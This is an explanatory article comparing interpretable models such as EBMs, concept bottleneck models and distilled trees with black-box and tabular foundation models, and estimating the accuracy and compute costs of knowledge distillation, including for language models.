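*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) compared EBMs with much stronger competing models. The researchers examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tasks that nobody would solve with a table. They tried up to 200 settings for each kind of model, then combined the best resulting models into a weighted average, called an ensemble.

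Erickson and colleagues' leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. A model with a 400-point lead over another should win on about 10 datasets for each one it loses. Elo ignores the size of each win, so they also report "improvability", which is how much lower the best model's error is than the given model's, averaged over all datasets.

| Model | Elo | Improvability |
|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned ensemble | 1569 | 6.4% |
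| LightGBM (boosted trees), tuned ensemble | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM, tuned ensemble | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest, default settings | 1000 | 21.0% |
| Linear model, tuned ensemble | 919 | 30.6% |

These ratings imply that the EBM beats LightGBM on about 20% of datasets and RealMLP on about 17%, but the margins are smaller than those win rates suggest. On a yes/no dataset where the best model has an AUC of 0.85, RealMLP would score 0.84, the EBM 0.825 and the linear model 0.78 if each were at its average distance from the best. Using curves and feature pairs instead of straight lines therefore recovers most of the linear model's loss, leaving the EBM about 0.015 AUC behind RealMLP.

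Much of that remainder comes from tuning and ensembling. With default settings, the EBM (1202) and LightGBM (1206) score almost the same, but these steps add 326 points to LightGBM and only 90 to the EBM. The full procedure took 417 seconds per 1,000 records for LightGBM, 1,332 for the EBM and 6,565 for RealMLP. At prediction time the EBM ensemble was the fastest, taking 0.2 seconds per 1,000 records, compared with 2.6 for LightGBM and 10.3 for RealMLP. A team that uses a boosted model with default settings may therefore lose no accuracy by switching to an EBM, but a team trying to maximize AUC would probably lose some.

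Interpretable models have since faced stronger competition from tabular foundation models, which are neural networks trained in advance on a huge number of tables. Such a model takes the bank's past loans and a new application together as input, and predicts the outcome without first being trained on those loans. According to Mindful Modeler's *The state of Tabular Foundation Models (2026)* (2026), the first of these models, TabPFN, appeared in 2022 and became a serious contender with its second version in early 2025. In the original TabArena results, that version led on datasets with up to 10,000 training records.

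The newer foundation models also do well on larger tables. They win about 83% of the time on TabBench V2, a benchmark run by a French company, according to Mindful Modeler's *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*. In tests by AIMultiple, an industry analyst firm, the best foundation model had an average AUC of 85.5% on medium-sized tables that mix numbers and categories, against 83.4% for the best older model. On large mixed tables, the averages were 89.2% and 87.6%. Logistic regression scored 91.2% against 93.7% on tables of numbers, but fell to 77.5% on mixed ones.

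The gap between EBMs and the most accurate models has probably widened since early 2025, because foundation models now beat boosted trees by one or two points of AUC, and boosted trees were already ahead of EBMs. Leaderboards can't confirm the size of the change. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which reproduces the 2026 TabArena ranking, places the EBM 16th, about 160 Elo points behind LightGBM. The difference was 240 points in 2025, but Elo ratings depend on which other models are included, so the EBM has not necessarily improved relative to LightGBM.

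The benchmarks may also overstate how well foundation models perform. *Beyond IID* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks consist mostly of tasks where these models already excel, and introduces a broader one that includes time-ordered and grouped data. TabArena's 51 datasets all suit a random split into training and test records. A bank has to train on past applicants and predict future ones, whose circumstances may differ, so a two-point lead on a random split may not hold in practice.

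### Images need concepts or examples

GAMs and short decision trees are of little use for photographs. The brightness of one pixel means nothing by itself, so a GAM with a curve for every pixel would be inaccurate and unreadable. An interpretable image model has to learn meaningful parts first, and researchers have mainly tried named concepts and typical examples.

In a concept bottleneck model, the first network scores a photograph of a bird on each named concept, such as "black wing". The second stage, often a simple linear model, makes its prediction from these scores alone. A person can read the scores, correct a wrong one and see how the prediction changes. Training also requires somebody to label the concepts in the images.

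In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues tested the idea on photographs of 200 bird species with 112 concepts. An ordinary network misidentified about 17.5% of the birds. The bottleneck model misidentified about 24% with its two stages trained separately, and about 20% with them trained together. On knee X-rays, the bottleneck model graded arthritis from concepts that radiologists use and was slightly more accurate than the ordinary network. Requiring a model to use concepts seems to sacrifice little accuracy when experts already base the answer on them.

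A prototype network compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. Chen, Li and colleagues introduced the best-known version in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The network learns ten prototypes for each species, each corresponding to a patch of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular bird. It measures how strongly each prototype resembles some part of the new image, then adds up the similarities to score each species. On the same collection of birds, its accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of an ordinary network with the same underlying design, and slightly higher with some designs. This explanation can mislead because the network computes similarity from its own internal features, so two patches may match on colour or texture when a person assumes they match on shape.

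*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (Oikarinen, Das and colleagues, 2023) later removed most of the labelling by having a language model propose the concepts and a network trained on captioned images score them. This made the method practical for ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 kinds of object, where the bottleneck model was right about 72% of the time and the ordinary network about 76%. Both the early results and these larger ones typically show a loss of a few percentage points.

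### Leakage and side channels

Suppose two species have identical concept labels, including black wings, and differ only in a detail of the tail that is not on the concept list. A true bottleneck could not tell them apart, but the concept scores are numbers rather than yes/no answers. If the first network gives "black wing" a score of 0.97 for one species and 0.91 for the other, the second stage can separate them perfectly. A person reading the explanation sees "black wing: yes" both times and cannot tell that information about the tail has leaked into the score. Training the two stages together encourages this leakage, because extra information that reaches the second stage lowers the error.

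Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) that learned concept scores contain information beyond the named concepts, a problem called leakage, and that the obvious remedies do not fully work. For example, rounding each score to 0 or 1 removes the extra information in the decimals, but it also discards uncertainty about features such as a blurred wing, and a long list of rounded scores can still encode other information. Srivastava, Yan and Weng showed in *VLG-CBM* (2024) that even a bottleneck of random, meaningless "concepts" can be accurate if it has enough of them, so they compare models at a fixed, small number of concepts per decision. Some of the accuracy reported for bottleneck models may come from leakage. If so, a bottleneck that uses only its named concepts loses more accuracy than the reported figures suggest.

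Another approach is to let the extra information through openly, using a side channel of unlabelled features that bypasses the concepts and goes straight to the final prediction. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022), Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou measured its effect on CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes. The original network was right about 70% of the time, and the version restricted to concepts was right about 52% of the time. Adding a side channel to the restricted version raised its accuracy to about 68%.

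Adding a side channel that bypasses the concepts recovers nearly all of the lost accuracy, but the concepts then no longer explain the whole decision. If the concepts add 1.0 to the score for "sparrow" and the side channel subtracts 1.5, the model rejects "sparrow" even though every displayed concept supports it. Correcting a concept by hand may also fail to change the answer. Yuksekgonul and colleagues reduce these problems by fitting the concepts first, then fitting the side channel only to what the concepts fail to predict. On CIFAR-100, the side channel still added 16 percentage points of accuracy that no named concept explains.

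## How much accuracy is lost when a complex model is distilled into a simple one?

A bank with an accurate black-box model (the teacher) can distil it by training a small tree or points card (the student) to imitate it. The bank usually trains the student on the real outcomes too, and hopes it will be more accurate than the same kind of model trained on the loan records alone.

### How the student learns

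The bank trains the teacher on its loan records as usual and then stops changing it. The teacher labels a set of applications with probabilities, such as a 30% chance of default. Training then adjusts the student to reduce a weighted sum of two errors, one against the teacher's probabilities and one against the true outcomes. Suh and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks*, use the standard formula:

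loss = α × T² × KL(teacher, student) + (1 − α) × CE(outcome, student)

- CE, the cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the student gave to what actually happened. If the student predicted an 80% chance of repayment and the applicant repaid, it is −ln 0.8, or 0.22.
- KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It adds up p × ln(p/q) over the possible answers, where p is the teacher's probability and q the student's. If the teacher predicts a 30% chance of default and the student 20%, it is 0.03. It is zero only if the two agree exactly.
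- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the teacher counts relative to the true outcomes.
- T is the temperature, which controls how soft the probabilities are.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced the temperature in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A classifier computes a score for each answer and turns the scores into probabilities by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total. With a temperature of T, it first divides every score by T. Suppose a network gives a handwritten 7 a score of 8 for "7", 4 for "1" and 2 for "2". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 98.0%, 1.8% and 0.2%. At a temperature of 4, they are 63%, 23% and 14%, so the student gets a much clearer signal that this 7 looks more like a 1 than a 2.

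Raising the temperature also weakens the teacher's influence on training. A change in the student's scores moves each probability only 1/T as much, and the teacher's and student's probabilities are also about 1/T as far apart. The factor of T² cancels both effects, so the bank can adjust the temperature without changing the balance set by α.

Soft labels carry more information than hard ones because they rank the wrong answers, as with the 7, and because they remove noise. Only the second reason applies to loans, where there is just one wrong answer. Suppose a certain kind of applicant defaults 30% of the time. Each record shows only whether one applicant defaulted, so estimating the rate with a standard error of three percentage points takes about 230 records. A good teacher has already pooled the evidence from similar borrowers and gives each of them a label close to 30%.

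The teacher can also label invented applications, which have no recorded outcomes, so the student's training set can be as large as needed. But more labels from the teacher can't correct the teacher's mistakes.

### Fidelity and accuracy are different

The bank needs the student model to be accurate if it will use the student to decide loans, but if the student is only a guide to the network, it needs fidelity, meaning agreement with the network. A student's accuracy only loosely limits its fidelity, and vice versa.

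Suppose the teacher is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applicants and the student disagrees with it about 60. With two possible answers, every disagreement either corrects one of the teacher's mistakes or adds a new one. If x of the 60 disagreements are corrections, the student repeats 100 − x of the teacher's mistakes and adds 60 − x of its own, for a total of 160 − 2x. Its error rate therefore ranges from 4%, if every disagreement is a correction, to 16%, if none is. If the disagreements fall at random, about six are corrections and the error rate is about 14.8%.

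If the teacher's error rate is e and the student disagrees with it at rate d, the student's error rate lies between |e − d| and e + d, even when there are more than two possible answers. Whenever the student is wrong, either the teacher is wrong too or the two disagree, so the student's error is at most e + d. Whenever the teacher is wrong, either the student is wrong too or they disagree, so the student's error is at least e − d. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so the student's error is also at least d − e.

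Accuracy is a poor test of fidelity, because two models that are each wrong about 10% of applicants could agree on every applicant or disagree on 20% of them. A student that matches the network's accuracy may therefore be a bad guide to how the network decides.

### Early results with trees

*Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presents Trepan, an algorithm that distills a neural network into a decision tree. Decision trees commonly run out of data as they grow. After five yes/no questions, 300 records leave only about nine per branch on average. Trepan generates more inputs that fit the answers so far and labels them with the network. On four problems, including heart disease and votes in the US Congress, the extracted trees were more accurate than trees that standard algorithms learned from the records, but less accurate than the networks.

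Frosst and Hinton (2017) tried a more flexible student in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*. Each branching point in their tree uses a weighted sum of all the pixels to set the probability of sending the image left or right. On MNIST's handwritten digits, a neural network was 99.21% accurate. A tree eight levels deep was 94.45% accurate when trained on the true labels alone, and 96.76% accurate when trained on both the true labels and the network's predictions.

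Distillation closed about half the gap, but the distilled tree still made four times as many mistakes as the network. Their error rates were 3.24% and 0.79%, so they must have disagreed on between 2.45% and 4.03% of the images. The tree is also harder to read than one might expect, because it has 255 branching points with 784 weights each, or about 200,000 weights in all. However, a person can display each set of weights as a picture and follow the eight sets used for any one digit.

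A student may fail to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) tested this by giving the student the same design as the teacher, so it could have reproduced every prediction with the right weights. The two models' predictions still often differed, even on the images used for distillation. The researchers attributed much of this to the training process, which tends to reach a different solution unless the student starts close to the teacher's weights. They also found that a closer match did not always make the student more accurate.

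So a low-fidelity student isn't necessarily too simple. The bank might get a better copy by training the same kind of model differently, but that isn't guaranteed.

### Logic networks on 20 tables

A differentiable logic network turns each number into yes/no conditions, such as "income above £30,000". Its gates combine the conditions two at a time with operations such as AND and OR, and a final layer counts the active gates for each answer. In one of Suh and Jha's examples, a network used four of 12 features and classified a patient as having hepatitis by eight counts to seven. A reader can trace each count back to conditions on the patient's blood tests.

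These networks are hard to train because the signal that corrects the early gates fades as it passes back through the layers. Suh and Jha expected soft labels to strengthen it. They trained an ordinary neural network as the teacher on each of 20 tabular datasets and tried four variants of distillation. The variants differed in how they chose α, T and the design, and in which part of training used the teacher. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a rare class counts as much as a common one.

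| Dataset | Teacher | Undistilled logic network | Worst distilled variant | Best distilled variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver disease | 79.3% | 59.4% | 59.9% | 74.9% |
| Heart disease | 83.8% | 79.7% | 75.7% | 86.6% |
| Bank customers leaving | 85.2% | 78.6% | 75.9% | 79.0% |
| Letters | 97.0% | 72.6% | 70.0% | 75.5% |
| Stroke | 94.9% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 75.4% |
| Average of all 20 | 85.5% | 76.9% | 76.4% | 77.9% |

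The last row shows each variant's average over all 20 datasets. The logic networks start 8.6 points behind their teachers, and the best variant recovers only one of those points. Most of that gain comes from the liver dataset, where accuracy rose by more than 15 points. Without that dataset, the average gain is about 0.2 points.

Choosing the best variant separately for each dataset would raise the average to 79.9%, but a bank couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the test scores when it chose. Luck could play a large part in its choice. On the heart disease data, one variant beat the teacher by almost three points and another fell four points below the undistilled network. Distillation is worth trying with these models, but the bank shouldn't expect it to make up for a student that is too limited or too hard to train.

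### Separating the teacher's errors from the student's

When a distilled model is wrong, it may have reproduced the original model's error or introduced its own. Researchers often can't tell which happened from real data, because they don't know the true probabilities. Pan, Meng and Suk (2026), in *Distilling Black-Box Machine Learning into a Small, Self-Explaining Language Model*, separated the two kinds of error using simulated data.

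The task was to estimate how much an advanced maths course would change each school pupil's chance of going to a four-year college. The teacher combined a statistical model with a breakdown of each estimate into an average effect and contributions from particular features. A large language model turned the breakdowns into written explanations, and the researchers used about 7,000 of these to train the student, a version of Google's Gemma with two billion active parameters. The student takes a pupil's details and produces a written estimate, the reasons for it and a recommendation.

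In the simulation, the researchers knew the course's true effect on every pupil. They compared a perfect teacher model, which supplied the true effects, with a realistic one, which estimated them from data. They also varied how many pupils the course would fail to help. The last two columns of the table cover only pupils whom the course would clearly harm.

| Teacher | Pupils not helped by the course | Teacher's correlation with the truth | Student's correlation with the truth | Harmed pupils the teacher recommends it to | Harmed pupils the student recommends it to |
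|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 3% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0% | 29% |
| Perfect | 28% | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0% | 3% |
| Realistic | 3% | 0.65 | 0.72 | 93% | 100% |
| Realistic | 28% | 0.66 | 0.73 | 39% | 37% |

With a perfect teacher, all of the student's errors come from distillation. Pan and colleagues call distillation "nearly lossless", which seems slightly overstated, since a correlation of 0.92 leaves about 15% of the variation in the effects unexplained. But the realistic teacher's own errors were much larger than those from distillation, so a bank in this position would gain more from improving the teacher than from improving the student.

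The student was also closer to the truth than its realistic teacher, so its low fidelity was useful here. The breakdown and the training probably smoothed out some of the noise in the teacher's estimates. The same smoothing is harmful when the exceptions are real. When pupils whom the course would harm were rare, the student recommended the course to 29% of them, even with a perfect teacher.

Something similar happened with real data from a US survey of high-school pupils. The teacher model recommended against the course for 34 of 1,834 test pupils, while the student model recommended it for all of them. The two models agreed on 98.1% of pupils, the same rate as for a rule that always recommends the course. Fidelity can therefore mislead in the same way as accuracy does when few borrowers default. The correlation between the two models' estimates, 0.71, better indicates how much the student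 model missed.

None of this was visible in the explanations. About 99% of them passed an automatic check that the text matched the figures and that the figures supported the recommendation, but the student had produced those figures itself, so a wrong estimate can still come with a consistent explanation. The student is also still a black box with two billion parameters, so people can read what it writes about its estimate but can't see how it computed the estimate.

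### A separate linear model for each case

A single points-based scorecard may be too simple to match a network on every input, but a curve is almost straight over a small enough range. In *Interpretable AI with local distillation*, Craig, Huang and Panigrahi (2026) therefore fit a new linear model for each case they predict. In their example, they predict the fuel economy of cars, using the tabular foundation model TabPFN as the teacher.

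1. They compare the teacher with one linear model for all cars, using held-back parts of the training data. The linear model's squared error was 12.81 and the teacher's 6.31, a ratio of 2.03. If the ratio is 1 or less, the teacher has nothing to offer and they keep the single linear model.
2. For each new car, they give more weight to training cars for which the teacher predicts similar fuel economy. A car whose prediction is one standard deviation away gets 37% of the weight of a car with the same prediction, and a car two standard deviations away gets 2%.
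3. They add the new car itself to the training data, with the teacher's prediction in place of the unknown answer. A better teacher gets more weight. For a typical car in this example, the teacher's prediction counted about as much as 24 similar cars.
4. They fit a linear model to the weighted data with the lasso, a method that sets many of the weights on features to exactly zero. This linear model makes the prediction.

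On test cars, the single linear model had a squared error of 10.81, the teacher 5.25 and the local models 5.59. The local models therefore achieved 94% of the teacher's improvement over the linear model. That was also the median across 17 datasets, and the range was 72% to 104%. The median gap between the local models and the teacher was 0.006 in R², the share of variation that a model explains. All 17 datasets had numerical targets and at most 4,177 records, so these results do not show how well the method would work for yes-or-no outcomes such as loan defaults, or on much larger tables.

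This is far more accurate than one would expect from a linear model, but a bank with 100,000 applicants now has up to 100,000 sets of weights instead of a single model to read. A loan officer can check the arithmetic for one person but can't see from one set of weights how the bank treats everybody. Craig and colleagues partly address this by grouping similar local models. In their data, cars fell into three groups, and the number of cylinders helped to predict fuel economy among the least efficient cars but not among the most efficient.

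The black box also remains part of every prediction, because it determines which past cases count and pulls the result towards its own output. The explanation is exact in that the displayed weights produce the prediction, but it doesn't show why the applicant got those weights.

Some of the weights are also unstable. Craig and colleagues test for this by adding a little random noise and refitting each model many times. The model for one car kept the car's weight in every refit but dropped horsepower in 30% of them. The problem was much worse in a breast cancer study, where models predicted the activity of one gene from 17,322 others. The typical local model used 94 genes, but only about 15 of them appeared in more than 90% of the refits.

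Even a stable weight can be wrong. In a simulation where the true local effect of every feature was known, the estimates for two features correlated fairly well with the true effects (0.63 to 0.79), but the estimates for a third correlated only weakly (0.14 to 0.34). The third feature's effect depended on the difference between the other two, and cases where that difference varied widely could have the same predicted outcome. The method treated those cases as neighbours and averaged their effects. An applicant could therefore get an accurate prediction but a misleading account of what a change in income would do.

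### Passing hard cases to the black box

A different compromise is to keep one readable tree and let it pass the cases it handles badly to a black box. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) builds trees in which each leaf is labelled "approve", "refuse" or "defer to the black box". Each deferred case adds a penalty λ, and a leaf defers if the black box's error on that leaf's cases plus λ is lower than the tree's own error.

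Suppose that 30% of the past applicants who reach a certain leaf defaulted, so the tree is wrong 30% of the time if it approves them all. If the network is wrong about 24% of them and λ is 0.05, deferring has a penalized error of 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29. This is below 0.30, so the tree defers to the network. If the bank cares more about explanations and sets λ to 0.10, the penalized error rises to 0.34 and the tree decides. The bank can vary λ to choose how much accuracy to give up for each additional applicant who gets an explanation.

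On a dataset of spam emails, the black box was right 94.7% of the time. The hybrid was right 93.6% of the time when the tree handled 31% of the emails, 90.9% when it handled 54%, and 83.0% when it handled 80%. Explaining the first third of the emails reduced accuracy only slightly because they were easy, and each further share reduced it more. The average loss over 15 datasets was smaller, with accuracy falling from about 85.4% to 83.9% as the minimum share of explained cases rose from a quarter to three-quarters.

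On the FICO credit data, the tree alone was right 69.6% of the time and the black box 73.0%. A hybrid in which the tree decided 82.4% of the cases and left the rest to the black box reached 71.7%, recovering more than half of the gap. But the seven-leaf optimal tree from Rudin and colleagues was right about 72% of the time on FICO's data without a black box. The comparison is rough because the test records and data preparation differed, and Schwartz and colleagues allowed only one cut-off for each numerical feature. It still suggests that a bank should look for a better tree before it gives up on explaining some of its decisions.

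Schwartz and colleagues tried three ways to build the hybrid, from an exhaustive search to growing an ordinary tree and then deciding which leaves should defer to the black box. The last and simplest method came within about 0.6 points of the others on average. They also prove that if the ordinary tree is already the best possible and the black box is equally accurate everywhere, no other hybrid tree that defers the same share of cases can have an error more than e(1 − 2e) below that of the simplest method's hybrid, where e is the ordinary tree's error without deferral. This limit is 8 percentage points for a tree with 10% error, and never more than 12.5. On synthetic data where the black box was good in one half and useless in the other, the methods that took this into account did clearly better.

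The approach also works with images if the tree takes named concepts as input. On the 200 bird species, a tree eight levels deep matched the accuracy of a concept bottleneck model whose second stage was a small neural network, and classified 57% of the images without deferring. For example, it recognised a green kingfisher from its concepts but deferred on a belted kingfisher after reaching the question about a grey back. A neural network predicted the concepts, so the path through the tree could describe the bird wrongly even when the species was right.

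The hybrid is easier to read than thousands of local models, because the same tree applies to everyone and people can see why it did or did not defer their case. But people whose cases it defers get no explanation of the decision itself. Simple rules also work badly for these people, so a bank that defers 18% of its applicants may well leave its most disputed decisions unexplained.

### Taking only the interactions from the black box

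The bank can also use the black box to design a readable model and then stop using the black box. A GAM's accuracy depends partly on which interactions it includes alongside its curves. The usual algorithm, FAST, considers only pairs of features and picks those that best explain the errors left by the curves. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a foundation model to select the interactions instead.

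The TabDistill method gives the training data to TabPFN, a foundation model, and then hides different combinations of features to see which ones jointly affect its predictions. It repeats this for every record, counts how often each interaction appears and passes the most frequent ones to an EBM, the boosted form of a GAM. The EBM takes only this list from TabPFN and learns from the true outcomes, so TabPFN's wrong predictions don't become training labels.

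Jia and colleagues compared nine ways to choose interactions on 79 datasets, all with fewer than 2,000 records and 10 features. For numerical targets, TabDistill had an average rank of 3.5 and FAST 4.6, where 1 is best. TabDistill's advantage was largest when the GAM was allowed only one interaction (1.8 against 3.6) and smaller with eight (4.2 against 4.9). For yes/no targets, TabDistill also ranked higher on accuracy, but FAST was slightly ahead on AUC with five or six interactions.

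Ranks do not measure how much accuracy the bank would gain. The gain may be small, judging by the one case that Jia and colleagues report in detail, the prices of 1,538 used Fiat 500s. TabDistill's interactions gave an R² of 0.860, compared with 0.851 for FAST's, and the average error in the predicted price was less than 1% smaller. Across a set of numerical datasets, the EBM with TabDistill's interactions ranked above boosted trees but below the foundation model.

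The resulting GAM makes every prediction by itself, and a person can inspect all of it, but it may be harder to read than the usual kind because TabDistill can choose interactions among three or more features. Five of the ten interactions it chose for the Fiats had at least three, including one that combined the car's model, its age, and the seller's latitude and longitude. With ten levels per feature, a two-feature term is a table of 100 cells, which fits on a page as a heat map. A three-feature term has 1,000 cells, and a four-feature term has 10,000.

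Some of these larger terms describe real patterns. In the Fiat data, the north-east had the highest median price for ordinary car models and the lowest for sport models. A table of two features could not show this if latitude and longitude are separate features. But the foundation model can also pass on a spurious interaction, which is much harder to spot among 10,000 cells than in a single curve.

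## How much compute does distillation use or save?

Distillation takes very little compute for the bank. Its network uses about 24,000 FLOPs per prediction, so labeling a million synthetic loan applications takes 24 billion FLOPs, less than a tenth of the compute used to train the network. A small decision tree trained on those labels then decides each loan with a handful of comparisons.

Large language models are a different matter. Their students are usually smaller networks, and companies distil them to save compute, not to read them.

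### The bill for one student

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its size is its number of parameters, or weights. By the usual rules of thumb, running a model takes 2 FLOPs per parameter per token and training it takes 6. Suppose a company has 100 billion tokens of text and wants to distil a 70-billion-parameter teacher into a 1-billion-parameter student.

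| Item | Calculation | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher, if none exists | 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion tokens | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Running the teacher over the text | 2 × 70 billion × 100 billion | 1.4 × 10²² |
| Training the student | 6 × 1 billion × 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Serving one token with the teacher | 2 × 70 billion | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| Serving one token with the student | 2 × 1 billion | 2 × 10⁹ |

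The first row uses a common guideline of 20 training tokens per parameter. If the teacher already exists, distillation takes 1.46 × 10²² FLOPs, 96% of which are used to run the teacher. Every token that the student serves instead of the teacher saves 1.38 × 10¹¹ FLOPs, so the savings match the compute used for distillation after about 106 billion tokens, or three and a half months for a service that handles a billion tokens a day.

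If the company would otherwise serve the teacher itself, it has to train the teacher either way, so that training doesn't change this break-even point. The training does count if the alternative is a small model trained without a teacher.

The calculation assumes that the student is good enough to replace the teacher. If the teacher has to redo half of the student's answers, the break-even point doubles to about 215 billion tokens. The 2-FLOP rule also leaves out some of the compute needed to relate each token to earlier ones and to score every possible next token. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) adds terms for both. With its formula, a 1-billion-parameter model with 20 layers and 4,096 tokens of context needs about 23% more compute than the rule predicts, while a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 5% more.

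Counting FLOPs probably understates the money saved per token served. A teacher can label many tokens of existing text at once, but a model writing an answer has to produce its tokens one after another, which usually makes worse use of the hardware.

### Storing the teacher's outputs

A company that wants five students of this size could run the teacher once and save its outputs. This would take 1.7 × 10²² FLOPs in total, compared with 7.3 × 10²² if it ran the teacher again for each student.

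Storing the teacher's outputs takes a lot of space because the teacher gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every position in the text. In *Rethinking Selective Knowledge Distillation*, Tavor, Ebenspanger and colleagues (2026) estimate that each position needs 200 kilobytes for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. At that rate, 100 billion tokens of text would need 20,000 terabytes, although the paper gives the total as 10,000.

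One remedy is to keep only the most likely tokens. Ryskulov, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Knowledge Distillation for LLMs*, kept the top 100 when they distilled an 8-billion-parameter model into one with 3.2 billion. Each training step took 18.5 seconds instead of 25.9, and peak memory fell from about 103 to 78 gigabytes. The time fell by 29%, less than the 45% saving in FLOPs that the rules of thumb predict.

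The training loss was nearly identical with and without truncation, but that is a weak check because truncation distorts what the student learns. Suppose the stored tokens hold 90% of the teacher's probability and one of them has 45%. The student minimises its loss by dividing 100% among the stored tokens, so it learns 50% for that token and zero for every token left out.

Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Logit Sampling*, avoid this by storing tokens drawn at random according to the teacher's probabilities. Unlikely tokens are then sometimes included, and the stored targets are correct on average. The table shows their results for a 300-million-parameter student and the storage that 100 billion tokens would need, using Tavor and colleagues' figure of three bytes per stored token.

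| What the student learns from | Loss (lower is better) | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| The text alone, with no teacher | 2.81 | 0.3 TB |
| The 12 likeliest tokens | 2.87 | 3.6 TB |
| The 100 likeliest tokens | 2.77 | 30 TB |
| About 12 sampled tokens | 2.75 | 3.6 TB |
| All the teacher's probabilities | 2.75 | 20,000 TB |

Training a student on only the teacher's 12 most likely tokens worked worse than training without a teacher, but sampling about 12 tokens from the teacher's predictions matched full distillation. Training from the stored samples was 1.7 to 2.6 times as fast as running the teacher during training. Busbridge and colleagues kept the 128 most likely tokens instead of sampling. This raised the student's loss by 0.11, but giving the true next token 30% of the weight in training brought the loss back to within 0.01 of full distillation.

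Discarding most of the teacher's probabilities doesn't reduce the compute needed for its first run, because the teacher has to calculate all of them first. To reduce that compute, the company has to label less text. Tavor and colleagues had the teacher label only the fifth of their texts on which the student was least certain, and also trained on fewer positions within each text. The whole process took 8 hours 46 minutes instead of 22 hours 52 minutes, and average accuracy was 64.4% instead of 64.6%.

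If selecting a fifth of the text worked equally well in the 70-billion-parameter example, the compute required would fall to about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOPs and the break-even point to 23 billion tokens. I doubt it would work as well, because Tavor and colleagues used 80 million tokens to improve a student that was already capable, and a student trained from scratch probably needs more varied text.

### When ordinary training is better

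The company could also train a 1-billion-parameter model directly on text, instead of distilling the teacher or continuing to serve it. The teacher's share of the distillation compute could then go toward training on more text. The full 1.46 × 10²² FLOPs used for distillation would be enough to train the model on 2.4 trillion tokens.

Busbridge and colleagues set out to predict which option gives the better model. They trained models with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, then fitted equations to the results. For ordinary training, the loss is

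L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens, E is the loss that no model can remove, and the other letters are fitted constants. For a distilled student, it is

L(student) = L(teacher) + g × (A′/N^α′ + B′/D^β′)^γ′.

The second term is the student's shortfall in imitating the teacher. It shrinks as the student gets larger or sees more text, but the factor g grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. Past some point, the shortfall grows faster than the teacher's loss falls, so a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

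The fitted equations give the following predictions for the example, if each teacher learned from 20 tokens per parameter.

| How the 1-billion-parameter model learns | Tokens it sees | Total FLOPs | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100 billion | 6 × 10²⁰ | 2.24 |
| Distillation from a 70-billion-parameter teacher | 100 billion | 1.46 × 10²² | 2.22 |
| Distillation from a 10-billion-parameter teacher | 100 billion | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.20 |
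| Ordinary training | 433 billion | 2.6 × 10²¹ | 2.17 |
| Ordinary training | 2.4 trillion | 1.46 × 10²² | 2.12 |

The equations are accurate to about 1% on the models that Busbridge and colleagues trained, but a 70-billion-parameter teacher is far larger than any of those, so the order of the first three rows is uncertain. The last row is clearer. With the same compute, ordinary training produces a model that assigns the correct next token a typical probability of 12%, compared with 11% for a model distilled from the large teacher.

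Distillation does better if somebody else has already produced the teacher's outputs. The company then uses only 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs whether or not it distills, and distilling from the 10-billion-parameter teacher lowers the loss from 2.24 to 2.20.

Busbridge and colleagues make the same distinction in general. If a company would have to train a teacher for only one student, training the student directly is more efficient. If the teacher already exists or will have other uses, distillation is more efficient up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. Beyond that, ordinary training catches up, because a teacher can speed up a student's learning but can't change what a network of that size can represent.

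The best teacher also depends on whether the company has to train it or only run it. If the company only runs it, the ideal teacher is a fairly small model that was trained for a very long time, because the compute needed for labelling depends on the teacher's size, not on how long it was trained.

But ordinary training needs much more text, and 2.4 trillion suitable tokens may not exist for a specialised subject. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) found that distillation could match ordinary training with about a third of the data. However, when they trained small language models on books and counted the compute used to run the teacher, distillation was less compute-efficient than ordinary training with two of the three teachers they tried.

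### Newer results on the choice of teacher

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, distilled each of 24 teachers into a student with 1.7 billion parameters, using 50 billion tokens each time. Relative to ordinary training, a teacher with 8 billion parameters improved the student's average benchmark accuracy by 4.3% when the teacher had been trained on 30 billion tokens, but by only 2.8% when it had been trained on 300 billion. A teacher the same size as the student also gave a 4.3% improvement after training on 300 billion tokens. Even a teacher with 0.7 billion parameters, trained on 30 billion tokens, improved accuracy by 1.3%.

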